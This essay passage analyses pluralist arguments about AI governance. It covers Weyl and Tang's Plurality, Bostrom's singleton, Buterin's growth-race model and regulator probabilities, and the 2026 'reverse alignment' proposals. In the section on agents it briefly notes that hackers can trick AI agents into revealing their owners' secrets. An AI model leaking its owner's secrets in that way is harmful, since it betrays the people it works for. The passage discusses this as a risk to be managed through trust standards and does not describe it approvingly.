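Weyl and Tang define Plurality in three parts, each linked to one person. The description of society as a fabric of overlapping affiliations comes from Arendt. The judgment that societies succeed largely by harnessing their diversity comes from Allen. The recommendation to use digital technology to harness that diversity comes from Tang. By separating these parts, *Plurality* avoids the simple error of inferring what is good from what exists.

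The gap in the argument is the later step from valuing diversity to wanting many AI systems. In *Living in a ⿻ World*, Weyl and Tang call for information and governance systems that "account for and resemble" the structure of society, as if doing one meant doing the other. A national statistics office can account for every religion and dialect in a country without resembling any of them. Similarly, one company could offer a different chatbot to every congregation and trade union.

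Uniform institutions have helped make societies plural. Weyl and Tang describe how state identity papers freed people to travel and deal with strangers without relying on their kin. Passport offices are highly centralized, but they helped people enter the intersecting social circles that Simmel described. So someone who values a plural society still has to show that many AI systems would serve it better than one well-run public system. The arguments for many systems concern knowledge, freedom and resilience, and the three thinkers don't support them equally.

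Dewey makes the best case from knowledge against a single intelligence, arguing that people know best what troubles them, as the wearer of a shoe knows where it pinches. Ostrom's irrigation studies support him, since the rules that lasted fitted local conditions. Simmel can explain why people in different positions notice different things, but not whether they judge them well. The case from knowledge weakens as machines improve, because a single system that talked to every citizen every day could learn more about what troubles them than any ministry ever has.

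Citizens might still be unable to make the system act on what it learned. Dewey argues that people can't make their rulers listen if they can't remove them. Simmel has more to offer on freedom. He thought modern people became freer as groups stopped claiming the whole of each member's life. If everyone relied on one intelligence for work, medicine, news and advice, it would surround all their other social circles and see into each, much as the medieval guild did. This objection holds even if the system is wise and kind.

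Weyl weakens this defence somewhat in a passage from his 2022 essay, reproduced by the P2P Foundation. He wants groups to answer to their members "without putting those individuals above the groups in fundamental significance", but the freedom Simmel described belongs to the person who can leave one group for another. The objection is also weak against the mildest singleton Bostrom imagined, which people would hardly notice.

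Ostrom is strongest on resilience, because in the cases she studied one village's failure didn't ruin the rest. Many AI systems would offer the same protection if they failed for different reasons and if each failure left people able to learn from it. Her cases met both conditions, but copies of one model might fail for the same reason, and an engineered pandemic would not leave people able to learn from it.

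### The faster rival

Knowledge, freedom and resilience are reasons for people to choose a plural order, but a rival might take that choice away. Institutions that consult everyone act slowly, so a company or government that does not could pull ahead until nobody could restrain it.

Buterin explains that this depends on how growth works. If every actor's capability grows by the same percentage each year, an actor with a 10% lead keeps a 10% lead. But suppose that the percentage itself rises with capability, perhaps because better AI speeds up AI research. A simple version of such growth is

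d*x*/d*t* = *x*², which gives *x*(*t*) = *x*₀ ÷ (1 − *x*₀*t*),

where *x* is capability, *x*₀ is its starting value and *t* is time. Here is what happens when one actor starts 10% ahead.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2.44 | 2.00 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 9.17 | 5.00 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 1,000% |

Soon afterwards the formula gives the leader infinite capability, so real growth could follow it only briefly. But a brief period would be enough for one actor to overtake the rest. Slow institutions are most dangerous under these conditions, because a short delay at the start does far more harm later.

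A plural order also has to stop any member that would do something catastrophic, and Bostrom's case for a singleton is strongest on this point. Two states racing to build a dangerous AI face the same dilemma as Ostrom's two herders, but the herders could pay someone to enforce an agreement, whereas sovereign states have no higher authority to enforce one. A singleton could enforce the agreement and end the race.

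Adding more authorities can either reduce this danger or increase it. Suppose that three regulators each fail to recognise a dangerous project 10% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If a developer needs approval from all three, the chance that a dangerous project goes ahead is

0.1³ = 0.1%.

If approval from any one of them is enough, the chance is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

A single regulator would let through 10% of harmful projects. Requiring several regulators to check the same project is much safer, but letting a project choose its jurisdiction is much more dangerous. Requiring several checks is also slower. If each regulator wrongly refuses 10% of harmless projects, all three together block 27% of them, and a rival that ignores the regulators gains an advantage.

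Weyl and Tang prefer global markets to a global government because, they argue in *Social Markets*, even voting involves deeper ties than trade and so puts more pressure on people to become alike. But the same chapter explains that market transactions leave out third parties who may suffer from them. Everyone endangered by a reckless AI developer is such a third party, so markets are weakest on the problem Bostrom wants a singleton to solve.

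Buterin has a better reply to the first danger, a runaway leader. He concedes that pluralism has lost before, when the Industrial Revolution did away with craft guilds and extended family ties. He blames what Weyl calls increasing returns, which occur when people produce more together than the total they could produce apart. Suppose *n* people working together produce *n*² units. Ten of them produce 100 units and nine produce 81, so each person adds 19. Paying each of the ten 19 units would take 190, but there are only 100. So an ordinary competitive market can't pay everyone for what they add, and whoever controls access to the joint product can become a monopolist.

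Buterin thinks the plural order has tools for this that the guilds lacked. Public funding can support work that benefits everyone, and limited property rights can give the builder of something very powerful only partial ownership of it. The growth model shows why this might work. If each actor's percentage growth depends on a shared pool of knowledge instead of its own capability, everyone grows at the same rate and a 10% lead stays at 10%, however fast the total rises.

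But somebody has to make the leader share before it is too strong to compel. That may be possible if the leader is a company within one country, but it is much harder if the leader is a powerful state, which raises Bostrom's problem again.

Sharing can also increase the second danger. Spreading capability prevents one actor from dominating the others, but it gives more actors the means to cause a disaster. One of the property schemes in *Social Markets* requires owners to state what their property is worth, pay tax on that amount, and sell to anyone who offers that price. An owner who claims that a $1 million building is worth only $200,000 saves tax but may lose the building. This is an ingenious way to keep land in use, but applying it to the world's most powerful AI system could give the most reckless buyer control of that system.

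A more promising reply would set a few binding rules and leave most other decisions about AI local. Every developer of a dangerous system would need approval from several independent bodies, and governments would enforce this requirement together. This meets the definition of polycentric governance, which always included shared rules, but it would also require a good deal of what Bostrom wanted from a singleton. Advocates who accept that much common authority can answer him, but those who rely on markets and voluntary cooperation have no convincing way to stop a determined state.

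### Buterin's verdict

Buterin is more optimistic, and calls rapid technological growth and plural governance "highly complementary". But he finds the book's ambitions rather small. Weyl and Tang hope to raise economic output by 10% through better workplaces and to extend life by two decades. He considers these good goals for the next ten years, but wants a future thousands of times better than the present. He thinks plural institutions would then be especially valuable for governing powerful tools such as technologies that deliberately cool the planet, which a few powerful countries might otherwise control.

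Buterin also doubts that the theory is as unified as it sounds. The claim that healthy connections between people matter is different from the claim that a voting rule should take account of them. Someone could use the funding formula to support international cooperation and still believe that great works come from a single author. He attributes some of this looseness to the book's many contributors, and says nineteenth-century liberalism was a similar mixture. Because the ideas are only loosely connected, evidence for one part of the programme doesn't necessarily support another.

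Buterin's most serious complaint is that Weyl and Tang write little about some ideas being better than others. They explain how to combine diverse perspectives, but a diverse group can still be wrong. Buterin suggests adding prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and lose money when they are mistaken. An ordinary prediction market gives a million dollars from one person the same weight as a dollar each from a million people, so he proposes giving everyone a small subsidy to bet with. These markets would improve decisions about matters of fact that become clear later, but they could not settle what a society should want.

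Buterin would start with social media, blockchain communities and local government. These are sensible places to experiment, since people can correct most mistakes there. But for the same reason, success there would be weak evidence that plural institutions could restrain a rival with a decisive lead in AI.

### Reverse alignment

In 2026, Weyl and Evans turned from criticising the goal of advanced AI to preparing society for it. With Chris White, who directs a laboratory at Microsoft Research, they published *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* in the magazine *Noema*. A coalition of 23 people from different sectors contributed to it. The paper opens with the American government's order against Anthropic's two models, issued a month earlier. They take the order as a sign that AI is advancing much faster than the institutions around it.

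Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue goals compatible with human values. Weyl and colleagues call this half of the problem. They use "reverse alignment" for the other half, which is to create and redesign institutions, norms and skills so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits. Even a perfectly aligned system, they argue, could do serious harm in a society that wasn't ready for it. They expect neglect to cause three kinds of failure:

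- Productivity rises but most people don't become more secure, because firms reorganise work faster than workers can retrain.
- Machines produce text, code and decisions faster than people can check them.
- Governments become far more capable of watching and controlling people, while courts and legislatures fall behind.

To prevent these failures, Weyl and colleagues propose work in twelve areas, from identity to job training. Some of this work continues earlier designs, such as having two trusted friends vouch for someone's identity instead of checking a fingerprint. The proposals for AI agents are newer. Companies build agents to help whoever asks, so hackers can trick the agents into revealing their owners' secrets. Weyl and colleagues want agents to begin with small exchanges, build a reputation and extend trust gradually, under standards that work across companies. Without such standards,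 agents would cooperate only within one company's products, and the largest companies would keep most of the gains.

Weyl and colleagues also give more attention to government power than *How AI Fails Us* did. The effort of building a legal case used to limit how many people an official could pursue at once, and AI removes that limit. They would therefore require permanent records of government decisions made with AI, give the public free legal models for contesting those decisions, and rebuild the technical staff of legislatures. These proposals are a practical version of Dewey's demand that the public be able to make specialists listen, though the paper doesn't mention Dewey, Simmel or Ostrom.

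The change since 2021 is large. *How AI Fails Us* urged researchers and funders to turn away from autonomous general intelligence, and an earlier website for Weyl and Tang's book criticized "authoritarian, centralized AI". Weyl and colleagues now write that their aim "is not to temper enthusiasm for what AI can do", and the last part of their paper is titled "Becoming Superintelligence, Together". They object that too little money goes into institutions, but they don't ask laboratories to stop pursuing more capable systems. Their plan to pay people for training data would even help the laboratories, which need new data for their next models.

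They still want AI to extend what people can do and the people who supply data to share in its value. They also still prefer trust based on many relationships to trust in a central authority. But they now treat the arrival of very powerful systems as a condition to plan for, whoever builds them. After five years of rapid progress, this is more realistic than the 2021 position. It also gives up the strongest means of preventing a single company from gaining control, which was to persuade people not to fund the attempt.

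Not all of their historical examples support decentralization. At Bretton Woods in 1944, 44 countries agreed on central institutions such as the International Monetary Fund. The Indian system that brought banking to hundreds of millions of people relies on Aadhaar, the biometric register that *Plurality* criticised. Weyl and colleagues present the system as both an achievement and a warning, because some of the poorest people have lost food rations and pensions when it failed.

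Timing is the most serious difficulty. Weyl and colleagues say that adapting to industry, electricity and the internet took decades of deliberate investment. They want an effort on that scale for a technology whose capabilities they expect to keep advancing faster than institutions can adapt. They propose exchanging staff between governments, laboratories and charities, and having funders promise to buy tools that nobody has built yet, as governments did with Covid-19 vaccines. These measures could speed up the work, but they include no way to slow a laboratory down if the institutions aren't ready in time.
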